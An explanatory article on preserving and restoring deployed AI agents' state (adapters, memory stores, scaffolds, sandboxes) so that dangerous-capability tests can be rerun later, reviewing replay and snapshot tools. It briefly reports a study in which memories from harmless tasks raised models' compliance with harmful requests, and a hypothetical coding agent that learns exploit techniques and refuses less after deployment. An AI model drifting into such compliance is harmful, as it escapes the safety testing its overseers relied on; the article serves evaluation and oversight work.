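# Saving and restoring the state of deployed AI agents for later capability tests

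## What a deployed agent's state consists of

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using software to do things like search the web, edit files, run code or send messages, often with little supervision. Most agents today run on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and manages its memory. Developers and government institutes test these systems before release. Some of these tests, called capability assessments, measure what a system can do. Testers worry most about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

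A capability assessment describes a system as it was when tested. That works well enough when a developer freezes a model's weights before testing and deploying it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) examines what happens when the weights keep changing after deployment. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot passes its safety tests and then trains on its users' reactions for six months. It picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it. It also refuses less, because users who argue with its refusals mostly turn out to have honest reasons. By then the test report describes weights that no longer exist. The article acknowledges that learning of this kind has not arrived at scale in frontier models. Lawfare also warns that training during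 use could let a model conduct a cyberattack that it could not have managed before.

The Oxford article treats memory as a separate matter because someone can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably cut a harmful pattern out of weights. That is a fair point about repair, but it doesn't make the old assessment valid, because an agent with frozen weights can still improve by keeping notes. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured this improvement on 97 simulated banking-support tasks. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, averaged 39.7% success over four rounds with memory, compared with 24.8% without it. Some of this gain is recall of answers, since the agent faced the same 97 tasks in every round. The researchers also work for the company that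 makes the memory system.

In a cleaner test, *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) let an agent practise on 60 episodes in a simulated environment with physical hazards, froze its memory every 20 episodes, and tested it each time on the same 90 separate episodes. The share of those test episodes it completed safely rose from 20.0% to 42.2%.

Memory can also change what an agent is willing to do, which matters for tests in which refusals hide ability. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks. On a web-browsing test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet then complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 17%, and GPT-4o with 50%, up from 37%. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the memories with padding of equal length, and the rates fell almost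 to their original levels. So the content of the memories caused the increase, without any change to the weights.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts continual learning by where the system keeps what it learns: in the current conversation, in a store that outlasts the conversation, or in the weights. A system can combine all three. An adapted instance is one deployed copy of an agent as it stands after its own memory, training, prompts or code have changed it. Its agent state is everything that determines how it will behave on its next task.

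Suppose a company puts an agent into service in September. The agent's base model has 70 billion weights, and every week the company retrains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour. By 1 March, the agent has written 20,000 notes to its memory store, and engineers have edited its prompts and code many times. The following September, someone asks whether the agent, as it stood on 1 March, could have broken into a corporate network. Nobody tested it for that in March, so the question is whether anyone can test it now.

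### The parts of agent state

The answer depends on what the company saved, and there is a lot to save.

| Part | What it contributes | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | General knowledge and skill | A switch to another model version |
| Adapter | Behaviour learned from this company's work | Weekly retraining |
| Memory store | Facts, rules and lessons from earlier sessions | The agent's own notes; automatic pruning and merging |
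| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | Edits by the developer or the company |
| Scaffold code | What reaches the model, and what happens to its output | Software releases |
| Tools and their versions | The actions open to the agent and the results it gets back | Updates by whoever runs the tool |
| Files and running processes | Work in progress on the agent's machine | The agent's own actions |
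| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of words; how long the model reasons | New defaults |
| Serving software and hardware | The computation that turns weights and a prompt into output | Upgrades and faults at the host |

The base weights are easy to preserve if the company holds its own copy, since they don't change between versions. The adapter is harder because last week's version is lost unless someone saves it. *PsyEvo* (2026) describes a counselling agent that retrains its adapter during use, and lists gradual behavioural drift from repeated updates as a deployment risk. It proposes fixed checks, versioning and rollback as controls, though their effectiveness still needs testing. The September tester also needs saved versions of the adapter.

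A memory store is of little use without the model that reads it. Tablan and colleagues froze the stores that two models had built and let each model read the other's. Mistral Large, an open-weights model, scored 22.4 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with no memory, while Claude gained only 6.6 points from Mistral's. If the invented company had kept all 20,000 notes but replaced the base model over the summer, a test in September would measure a combination that did not exist in March. The company also can't always rebuild a store from the agent's own writes. In the system that Tablan and colleagues used, background programs prune old notes, reconcile conflicting ones and derive new ones.

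The scaffold can affect measured ability more than a model upgrade does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning between requests in an opaque form and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar claim about the company's own earlier scores. A tester in September who runs the March agent's weights in the wrong scaffold could therefore badly misjudge that agent's ability.

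Settings and prompts have smaller effects that are still large enough for users to notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in March and April 2026 to changes in the company's coding agent, with no fault in the underlying model service. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the complaints at first, and the reasoning bug, which unrelated internal experiments had masked, took over a week to track down. Reconstructing an agent long afterwards would probably be harder, since Anthropic had the code, the weights and the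 engineers, and was investigating recent events.

The serving layer can also change an agent's answers, even when every other part stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes intermittently worse answers in August and early September 2025 to infrastructure bugs.

The remaining part of an agent's state is the machine it works on. *Two Roads to Durable Agents* (Allam, 2025), a talk by a co-founder of the infrastructure company Trigger.dev, separates an agent's conversation from its execution state. An agent may have copied a code repository, installed packages, loaded data and started a server. Saving only the conversation preserves the messages about this work but not the packages or the server. A snapshot, a saved copy of state that a system can restart from, can capture the machine too. Allam reports that his company takes one in slightly under a second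 and restores it in a few hundred milliseconds. He is describing his own product and doesn't specify the hardware, but the figures suggest that speed is not the main obstacle to saving and restoring the machine.

### Reading, replaying and restoring

"Going back" to an earlier agent can mean different things. The simplest is reading a log of the inputs and outputs of the model and its tools, which shows what the agent did on a given day and sometimes why.

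An engineer can also replay a run by running the agent's code again and feeding it the recorded outputs. Allam gives the example of a program that fetches an online order, charges the customer's card and then fails to send the receipt. Running the program again without replay would charge the card twice. A replay system instead returns the saved result of the charge and continues to the receipt. For an agent, every model call and tool call becomes a recorded step. Replay is useful for recovering from crashes and finding faults in the scaffold.

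Restoring an agent means starting it from a snapshot so that it can act afresh on new tasks. Only a restore permits a new capability assessment. Suppose the September testers have a hundred network-intrusion exercises. The company's logs contain no attempt at any of them because the agent was never given them, and a replay cannot supply one because it takes its answers from the record. The engineers could let the replay finish and then give the first exercise to a live model, but they would then be relying on a restore, and the result would depend on whether the live model, adapter, notes and scaffold are the ones from March.

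If an agent's logs record that it broke into a system in February, that is evidence that it could do so at the time. But logs without break-ins show very little about whether the agent could break in, because an agent that processes invoices has no occasion to try.

The company might be able to recreate the March agent without a snapshot by running the release version through six months of logged experience, if it had kept every input to every update. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic in the mathematical sense, so that tiny differences in state or input grow into large differences in behaviour. They raise this as a possibility for researchers to test and don't claim that today's agents behave this way, but it is still a reason to prefer a saved copy.

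*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a proper restore in the laboratory. Its benchmark, EvoPathBench, gives agents a series of trading tasks with five chances to update their memories or skills. The researchers save this stored material before the first update and after each one, then test a read-only copy of each of the six saved states on tasks that the agent never learns from. The base model and tools stay the same throughout. The read-only copy matters because an agent that took notes during one test would start the next with a different state. Testers of a deployed agent would get the same protection by starting each test from a fresh fork, a separate copy whose changes don't affect the original.

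The researchers also test each state with the stored material switched off, and compare it with an agent that did the same tasks without learning, to determine how much of a change comes from the memory. *DelegateEval* (2026) sets a rule that evaluators should compare the versions before and after an update on independent tasks, and report that attribution is impossible where they cannot match the versions.

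Testing the agent as it stands in September is a poor substitute for testing its March state, because an agent can lose abilities as well as gain them. An agent that fails an intrusion exercise in September may have been able to pass it in March. EvoPathBench measures how much of an early skill survives three unrelated updates. Of nine methods, eight lost no more than the non-learning baseline. The ninth, SkillOpt, lost more, and its excess loss in the worst tenth of outcomes was about ten times its average.

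### The same output or the same success rate

Even a perfectly restored agent may give different outputs each time it runs from the same state and input. This is called nondeterminism, and it happens partly because most systems choose words with some randomness and partly because the arithmetic on a server can vary slightly between runs. Reassessment is still possible because a capability assessment measures how often an agent succeeds, and two agents can have the same success rate without ever producing the same sentence. Lin and colleagues run each frozen state more than once on the same task to separate chance from the effect of the state.

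Comparing success rates requires many attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and testers make *n* independent attempts in each of two runs, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). At a true rate of 40% and 100 attempts per run, that is about 7 percentage points, so two tests of an identical agent could differ by 13 points by chance. With 1,500 attempts per run, the 95% margin shrinks to about 3.5 points. Repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent because they share that task's difficulty, so Tablan and colleagues treat the task as the unit when they calculate their margins.

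Reproducing an agent's exact outputs is still useful for some purposes. An investigator who wants to know why an agent sent a particular email needs the restored agent to produce that email, or something very close to it. A word-for-word match with an output recorded in March is also decent evidence that the restore worked. Equal success rates are weaker evidence, since two different agents can have the same average and fail at different things.

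### What Ezell and colleagues would have developers keep

The fullest published list of what to save comes from research on accidents involving AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace a chain of causes. The causes may lie in the system (its training, system prompt and scaffold), in the context (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered), or in what the paper calls cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. The paper matches each type of cause to the information that could reveal it.

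| Category | Information |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts; user prompts; external information; scaffold component logs; reasoning traces; responses and actions; log metadata such as timestamps |
| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs; system artifacts; system configurations such as seeds, version and temperature\*; access to the model and system\* |
| Tool-related information | Identity and version; actions and services enabled; usage guides; access requirements; personalisation and stored data; tool state; errors and limitations |

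Ezell and colleagues added the asterisks to mark information useful mainly for reconstruction. Only two of the eighteen items have one, though they add in their text that reconstruction also needs the complete inputs to the model. A seed is the number that fixes a system's random choices, and temperature sets how random those choices are.

The paper recommends that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers. They could keep these logs for a limited initial period and extend it when an investigation needs more time or when an agent works in a riskier setting, for instance with access to a user's accounts. For tools, companies should keep the agent's calls, the responses, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction. For each new model version, they should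 keep a change log that covers the training data, feedback, learning methods and changes to the scaffold. In severe cases, investigators might also get secure access to the scaffold code and the model itself, in the same version and runtime environment as at the time of the incident. The paper acknowledges that storage costs and privacy are reasons to keep less. A fuller investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, a contract under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs by default.

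This advice is sensible for explaining an accident but insufficient for running a new test. Suppose the invented company had followed it fully. Its logs would contain every note that the agent retrieved in February, but a note that the agent wrote in October and never retrieved again might exist only in the memory store, which has changed since. The change log would describe how each weekly adapter was trained but would not contain its weights. The access that Ezell and colleagues want for investigators requires somebody to still have the old version, yet their retention advice does not include keeping it. In September the company could probably explain a mistake that its agent made on 1 March. To give that agent a hundred new exercises, it would also need copies of the adapter and the memory store from that day.

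## Replaying recorded runs: agrepl and Chronicle

Replay takes its answers from complete logs, so engineers can use it even when nobody has saved the agent. Replay tools differ in where they capture those answers and how they match new requests to them.

### Recording at the network layer

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, an open-source command-line tool for debugging agents. It captures traffic with a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the network. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so agrepl generates its own security certificate to let the proxy read it. Developers don't have to change the agent's code. The tool saves each run as a text file that engineers can share.

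To replay a run, agrepl starts the original command again and blocks all access to the outside network. A matching function, K(*s*), turns each request *s* into a key, which agrepl uses to find the recorded response. The key has to leave out details that change with every run, such as the current time, because otherwise no request would match its recording. But if it left out part of the prompt, two different questions could get the same answer. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes another replay system with strict matching. Its key for a model call is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request, including the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's name and the tool definitions, so changing one word of the prompt changes the key.

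Mudasiru also proves a determinism invariant, a guarantee that replaying the same recording always produces the same run. Such a guarantee follows by induction. The code starts from the same input, so its first request is the same as before. That request has the same key, so the code receives the recorded answer. Its second request is therefore also the same, and so on to the end of the run. This only works if the code depends on nothing except its input and the recorded answers. A program that reads the clock, for example, may send a different request on replay. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict mode that fails when this happens and reports which event caused it.

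Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0, the maximum, and a median cut of 98.3% in the time per step across five workloads and 250 replays. Replay is faster because agrepl reads the model's stored answers from a file, which takes much less time than calling the model again. The project's README describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", and agrepl's *Why Local-First?* explains that storing the answers removes the model's nondeterminism.

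### Running new code inside an old run

An engineer can't use a full replay to check whether a repaired tool works, because the replay returns the tool's old output whatever the new code would have done. The system in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this by running part of the agent live. Developers mark each boundary, meaning a place where the code calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Each time the code crosses a boundary, the system saves the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. The engineer then picks some crossings to run live with new code and takes the rest from the record, which the paper calls cut-point replay.

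In one of the paper's six test incidents, an agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 of stock, but its order tool treats the figure as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The cut-point test takes the model's first answer from the record and runs the order tool live. The test fails with the original tool, which makes the oversized sale again, and passes with a repaired tool that has a cap to block the sale. When the researchers took every answer from the record, including the tool's, the test failed for both versions.

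The cut-point tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents, and full replay reproduced every run identically across 20 repetitions. However, the six agents used simulated models that always give the same answer, so an ordinary rerun should have matched too. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that they validated the replay mechanism but did not test it on runs from a real, nondeterministic provider. Recording took only 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per crossing, although a real agent's prompts would take up far more space than those in these three-step examples.

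The researchers also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which the tests would catch. Cut-point tests caught 51, including every change that let the unsafe action through, while the tests that took everything from the record caught none. No test built from these recordings could have caught another 110, because they did not change the guard's decision on the recorded input or were in code that this input never reached. Each recording covers a single input, which is enough to check that an old bug stays fixed.

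### Requests that nobody recorded

Suppose the invented company recorded its agent paying an invoice on 1 March. The model read the invoice and requested the supplier's details from a database, which returned a bank account. The model then called the payment tool to send £1,840 to that account. In September, engineers add a safety check to the scaffold that fetches the supplier's past payments and shows them to the model before any payment. When the engineers replay the March run with the new code, the recording supplies the model's two responses and the bank account. The replay breaks when the code tries to fetch the supplier's payment history, which isn't in the recording because the March agent never requested it.

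If the engineers let this one request through to the live database, it would return the history as of September, which includes the payment that this run made in March. Even if they found the correct history, the next request to the model would contain text that wasn't in the recorded run. That request would have no recorded answer either, so they would have to run a model from then on. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) accounts for this limit by counting a replay as support for a comparison only when the recorded outputs cover everything that the alternative decision depends on.

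Editing the system prompt causes trouble even earlier, because the prompt is part of the first request. agrepl's *Debug AI agents with deterministic replay* advertises that users can "tweak prompts" and test again instantly. This is misleading if it means they can see the new prompt's effect offline, because the model produced the recorded answers from the old prompt. A strict key would find no match for the new prompt, and a looser key would return an answer recorded for the old one. The project's roadmap includes fuzzy matching, which could help when two requests differ only in formatting but would make wrong answers more likely.

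Chronicle has a different weakness. It looks up a recorded answer by the name of the boundary and the number of times the code has crossed it. An extra or missing call raises an error, but Chronicle doesn't detect a change in order that keeps the counts the same. By the same rule, a model call with a changed prompt would receive the old answer. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can look up an insurance application and a policy in either order. If a replay tool returns results in a fixed order, with the application first, an agent that looks up the policy first gets the wrong document. The paper's remedy is to match each call by its arguments and the state of the simulated session, which fixes reordering but can't produce a document that wasn't recorded.

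Designers also have to decide what a replay does when a call matches no recording. *Pollard* (2026) offers a strict mode, in which the replay fails without making the call, and a hybrid mode, which makes the call live and records the result. Each step's identifier depends on the steps before it, so one early change prevents every later recording on that path from matching. Hybrid mode is convenient for development but risky for reassessment, because it can mix answers from a March model and a September model in one run. Strict mode at least shows where no recording matched.

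Another way to handle new tool calls is to preserve the source of the answers. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its real tools again, so a different result could come from the agent or from data that has changed since. In a controlled replay, the model still runs, but the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a set rule for answering tool calls. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of answers is not enough if the agent makes different calls. In the invoice example, a copy of the supplier and payment databases from 1 March could answer the new request that the recording could not.

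This matters even if nobody has changed the agent. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial tasks. On one set of tasks involving faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For one record with a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool that escalates a problem to a human only in the first. A live model will often diverge from the recording within a few steps, so a tester running one needs tools that can respond to any call it makes.

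### What a perfect score measures

A fidelity of 1.0 in agrepl doesn't show that a replay has reconstructed the agent, because a full replay never calls the model. If the invented company had deleted its March adapter and lost its copy of the base model, a full replay of the March recording would still score 1.0. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another replay system, promises determinism only when stored answers replace the model, and makes no such promise about running an agent live.

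A perfect replay is evidence about the scaffold, however. If the code sends exactly the same requests in September as it did in March, the company probably has the right code and prompts, at least for the parts that the run used. Replay can also reveal a change in memory. A network proxy would not record a local file where the agent keeps its notes, but any notes that the agent retrieved would appear in its recorded prompts. If those notes have since changed, the new prompt will differ from the recorded one and a strict match will fail. The engineers would then know that the memory was wrong, but they would have recovered only the notes that appeared in the recorded prompts.

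A recording also provides little evidence of how reliably the agent could repeat what it did. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, took 54 tasks that multi-agent systems had completed successfully and ran each one three more times with the same configuration. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed. Replaying the 54 original recordings in full would have shown 54 successes every time. Some drop was likely, since the researchers chose these runs because they had succeeded, and the systems used web tools whose responses may also have changed. Still, only live attempts could show that the success rate was about 48% rather than 100%.

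Recordings usually include the model's name and settings, which would help someone restore the agent, but these records can be wrong. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests had omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. Someone who rebuilt those agents from the logs would have chosen the wrong temperature. The paper recommends recording both the settings the experimenter asked for and those the software actually sent.

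### Starting a live test from a recording

This standard is arguably too strict. Replay is mainly a way to find out why something went wrong, so it doesn't have to continue to the end of a run. Engineers can use it to return an agent to a particular moment and then let a live model take over. The evidence mostly supports this view.

Luan and colleagues built a tool called SymTrace to do this. For every run it saves a replay bundle:

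*S* = ⟨*T*, *s*₀, *c*, *G*, *O*, *R*⟩

Here *T* is the task, *s*₀ is the starting state as the tool represents it, and *c* is the configuration. *G* is a graph of the dependencies between events, *O* is their order, and *R* holds the requests and answers. SymTrace restarts the system and returns recorded answers up to a chosen point, checking the position and content of each request. Any mismatch ends the replay. From the chosen point on, the models and tools answer live.

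The researchers tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks. It rebuilt the steps before the failure exactly in every case. The original failure then recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the researchers restarted the task from the beginning. When the failure didn't recur, the cause was mostly what happened after the live system took over. On one task, three replays rebuilt identical histories and then gave three different answers. On another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the new one with a "too many requests" error. Replay's advantage over restarting grew with the number of rebuilt steps, from 9.8 percentage points for two or three steps to 25.7 points for nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check suggested that up to 7% of its judgments could be wrong.

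The researchers also used SymTrace to repair failed runs. Software flagged a suspicious step, and the researchers returned the system to that step with an added instruction on how to fix the problem. One such attempt per run repaired 20.15% of the failed runs, compared with 6.9% for up to three fresh starts. Returning to an arbitrary step repaired only 3.73%, so replay alone did not produce the gain. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much came from the advice.

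The bundle contains neither the model's weights nor a full copy of the outside world. In this study, the systems reached their model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by name through an online service. Anyone who resumes a run next year may get a different model under that name, or none at all. SymTrace's guarantee also requires someone to reset or restore any relevant external state. Chronicle has the same requirement because its recordings are not snapshots of external systems, according to a summary of a talk about it published by the conference organiser AI Engineer. Chronicle also sensibly removes secrets before saving anything, but a live model that resumes from the edited text will see a slightly different history from the original.

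One way to restore an agent's working files is to rerun its recorded commands. Gonuguntla (2026) did this in *The Replay Gap* with agents that fix software bugs. For each test, Gonuguntla started a fresh container, an isolated environment with a standard set of files, and reran every command the agent had issued up to the chosen point. A live model then received the recorded conversation and continued from there. Of 708 reconstructions, 707 returned the same success and error codes as the original run. The tasks suited this method because each began from a published container image. Commands that move money or send email can't safely run twice, and for long sessions a snapshot of the files and processes would be quicker.

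Gonuguntla's main experiment switched to a different model partway through a run. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Gonuguntla also used logs of each model working alone to predict which switched runs would succeed. The predictions missed all three actual successes and wrongly included two other runs. The evidence about predictions is much weaker than the evidence that a replacement model acts differently, because five cases are too few to measure how often such predictions fail, and the two small models in the experiment solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own.

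The September testers could therefore use a good recording to restore the conversation, and perhaps the working files, as they were on the afternoon of 1 March, and start an intrusion exercise from that point. If the March weights are gone and a newer model has to take the next step, the test will measure how well the newer model continues the March agent's work.

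## Restoring files, processes and messages: Inspect and Planarian

Engineers can save an agent's files, and perhaps its running programs, while it works, rather than rerunning its old commands to get the files back. Many agents already run in a sandbox, an environment that isolates their programs from the rest of the machine, so a snapshot system can copy everything inside it.

### Inspect's checkpoints

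Inspect is the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Some Inspect tests run for days, and a crash near the end would waste that work. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes a feature that periodically saves each sample (one attempt at one test task).

A checkpoint contains the agent's state, such as its messages and any summaries that have replaced older messages. It also contains the sample's event history, a small store of shared data, and files from chosen directories in the sandbox (only the home directory by default). Inspect takes a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens unless the user picks another interval, and it always waits for the agent to finish its turn first.

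To resume a crashed sample, Inspect starts a fresh container, runs the task's setup script and copies the saved directories into place. It then gives the agent its saved messages, reloads the event history and runs the model live from that point.

Anything running in the old container is lost, including background programs, open network connections and data in memory. Inspect also doesn't save files outside the chosen directories or in any folder named ".cache". UK AISI leaves the agent to handle these gaps. The scaffold's author also has to register each variable that Inspect should save, and Inspect won't restore any that the author forgets.

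Inspect writes restored files with administrator rights, so it rejects any snapshot containing certain risky kinds of file, including programs that run with their owner's privileges instead of the user's. This is a particular problem for intrusion tests, because an attacker on a Linux machine might create such a program to keep administrator access. If an agent did this in a saved directory, Inspect could not resume the sample.

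METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, runs Inspect through its own platform. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, the platform leaves checkpointing off by default and saves no sandbox files unless the task names them. Most agents used on the platform don't support checkpointing yet. Turning it on for an unsupported agent produces no checkpoints and no error, so METR tells users to try a short run first.

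### Planarian's statepoints

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that can also restore running programs. Each snapshot, called a statepoint, covers both local state, which is the files and processes inside the sandbox, and remote state, which is whatever the agent has changed in outside services, such as database rows. The company can copy local state because it controls the machine, but it can reach remote state only by sending requests to the service.

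To take a statepoint, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It saves the memory of the running processes, or only the parts that have changed since the last snapshot. It doesn't need to copy the file system at this point, because the file system keeps old blocks of data when a program writes new ones. Planarian then records its position in a numbered list of requests to outside services and unfreezes the sandbox. If any step fails, the statepoint is invalid.

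Planarian needs only that position in the list to restore remote state, because it sends every request that changes a service through a proxy that saves what is needed to undo it. For example, if an agent asks to delete an invoice from a database, the proxy saves the row, deletes it and records which rows changed, in a single transaction. To return to an earlier statepoint, Planarian undoes the later requests in reverse order, then restores the files and finally the processes. The proxy rejects any request it can't undo, and the prototype handles only SQL databases.

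Planarian slows the agent only slightly, partly because it can take snapshots while the agent waits for its model to answer. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls on nine system-administration tasks and found that Planarian added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for a version that made a full copy each time. On 16 software-configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3% and the full-copy version added 59%. On 50 database tasks, which included undoing the agent's changes, Planarian added 3%.

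Guo and colleagues report times but not how much disk space the statepoints use. As a rough guide, saving a full copy of 8 GB of memory every week for six months would take 208 GB before compression, which is not much for a company. Saving only the changes takes less space but makes old snapshots harder to prune, because restoring a snapshot requires every earlier memory snapshot back to the last full copy.

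Two features of Planarian suit its purpose but not a later capability test. First, it doesn't rewind the agent's conversation, because an agent that has just failed should remember why. Testers who want the March agent would have to save its messages separately. Second, a fork copies only the local state. If a service can undo changes but can't branch its data, Planarian cuts the fork off from that service so that the two copies of the agent don't interfere with each other. Guo and colleagues name Neon and Dolt as examples of databases that do support branches.

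### AgentRewind and the cost of a mismatch

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores messages and files together, built for agents that get stuck on long engineering tasks. The system writes a record for every model call and tool call, and saves the workspace (the agent's working directory) in a hidden version-control repository between calls. Each record identifies the versions of the files before and after the call.

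An agent can return to any earlier model call. AgentRewind starts a new process, takes the earlier model and tool outputs from the log, and resets the files to the version recorded at the chosen call. It then runs that call live, with the original messages plus a note from the agent about what went wrong. It can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a network request or a change in an online service. It also leaves out files that hold secrets.

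The researchers tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After a failed submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it carried on after a failure, 78.0% when it restarted from scratch with notes, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2% respectively, though the gain from 43.1% to 51.2% was not statistically significant. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's score from 78.7% to 83.1%.

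A smaller experiment looks more like what the September testers would do. The researchers made two copies of the messages and files from each of 50 failed runs. They let one copy carry on and made the other able to rewind. The copies that simply carried on recovered in 8% of cases, compared with 30% for those that could rewind. Each pair began from the same saved state, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewinding fairly well.

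GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9% with a version that restored the messages but left the files as they were, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. Restoring the files but not the messages gave 65.9%. These agents could rewind repeatedly, so a single mismatched restore might do less harm. Still, testers who paired the March conversation with files from April could easily conclude that the agent was less capable than it was. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes another snapshot system, warns of a similar problem when a restored process works on files that have changed since its memory was saved.

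Snapshot tools can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Rewinding gives an agent an advantage, so testers who restore an agent with AgentRewind should remove the rewind tool before the test, unless the agent had it in March. Taking snapshots may itself affect scores. In Planarian's game experiments, agents scored higher when the system took snapshots, even though they could not use them. Guo and colleagues included this condition because snapshots might alter the timing of the game.

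### One unfinished task

At three o'clock on 1 March, the invented company's agent is halfway through checking a supplier's invoices. It has exchanged 60 messages with its model and written half a report. A Python process holds the month's accounts in memory, including corrections that the agent hasn't saved to a file. The agent has logged in to the supplier's website and marked twelve invoices as disputed in the supplier's database.

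| State | Inspect | Planarian | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 messages | Restored if the scaffold registers them | Left to the scaffold | Restored from the log |
| Half-written report | Restored if it is in a chosen directory | Restored | Restored if it is in the workspace |
| Python process with unsaved corrections | Lost | Restored | Lost |
| Login session | At most a saved login file | The agent's side only | At most a saved login file |
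| Twelve disputes in the supplier's database | Not restored | Can be undone only through a supported proxy | Not restored |

The login fails because a session depends on both the agent's token and the website's record that the token is valid. Planarian could restore the token and the program that was using it, but by September the website almost certainly no longer has that record.

The database is harder to restore. Planarian's method would require the supplier to let the company's proxy add its own commands to every change. It also assumes that nobody else alters the data the agent can see. Compensation is a sensible way to reverse a mistake made ten minutes ago. But by September, the supplier's staff will have settled the disputes and entered thousands of new invoices, so undoing the agent's twelve changes would damage the supplier's real records without bringing back the database of 1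 March.

### Substitutes for outside services

The restored agent shouldn't use the live service anyway. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, points out that a restored agent words its requests slightly differently, so a service may treat a retried payment as a new one. Live services also change. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of website tasks expired within a year. The September testers also can't let the agent attempt a break-in on a real supplier.

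So the testers need a substitute, ideally a private copy of the database from 1 March. If the supplier won't provide one, they have to build an imitation. *ClawsBench* (2026) does this for Gmail, Slack and three other office services, each with its own small database that changes as the agent acts. Comparing the imitations with real accounts exposed 11 recurring types of bug. *MCP-Persona* (2026) infers the state that the real service must have been in from a recorded exchange, loads that state into its simulator and compares the answers. The company could do the same with its March logs, though it would recover only the invoices that the agent's requests had touched.

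A language model can also invent the service's answers during the test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator that does this without a full database, using rules to keep each answer consistent with earlier ones. This is useful when nobody has the data, but the answers are only plausible guesses about what the service contained.

*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that imitation services are good enough because a correct request to a fake Gmail has the same form as one to the real Gmail, and so shows the same skill. The paper acknowledges that real services change and have complicated logins, but doesn't consider handling either to be part of the core ability to use tools. That is reasonable for a test of office work, but not for an intrusion test, where getting past the login may be the agent's main task.

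Substitutes often make tasks easier. The imitation applications in *CUA-Gym* (2026) have no sign-in and make no outside network calls. Test websites also tend to work every time. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added common network and website failures to three popular benchmarks, and agents' success rates dropped significantly. An agent that passes a test on a clean imitation might therefore have failed on the real service in March.

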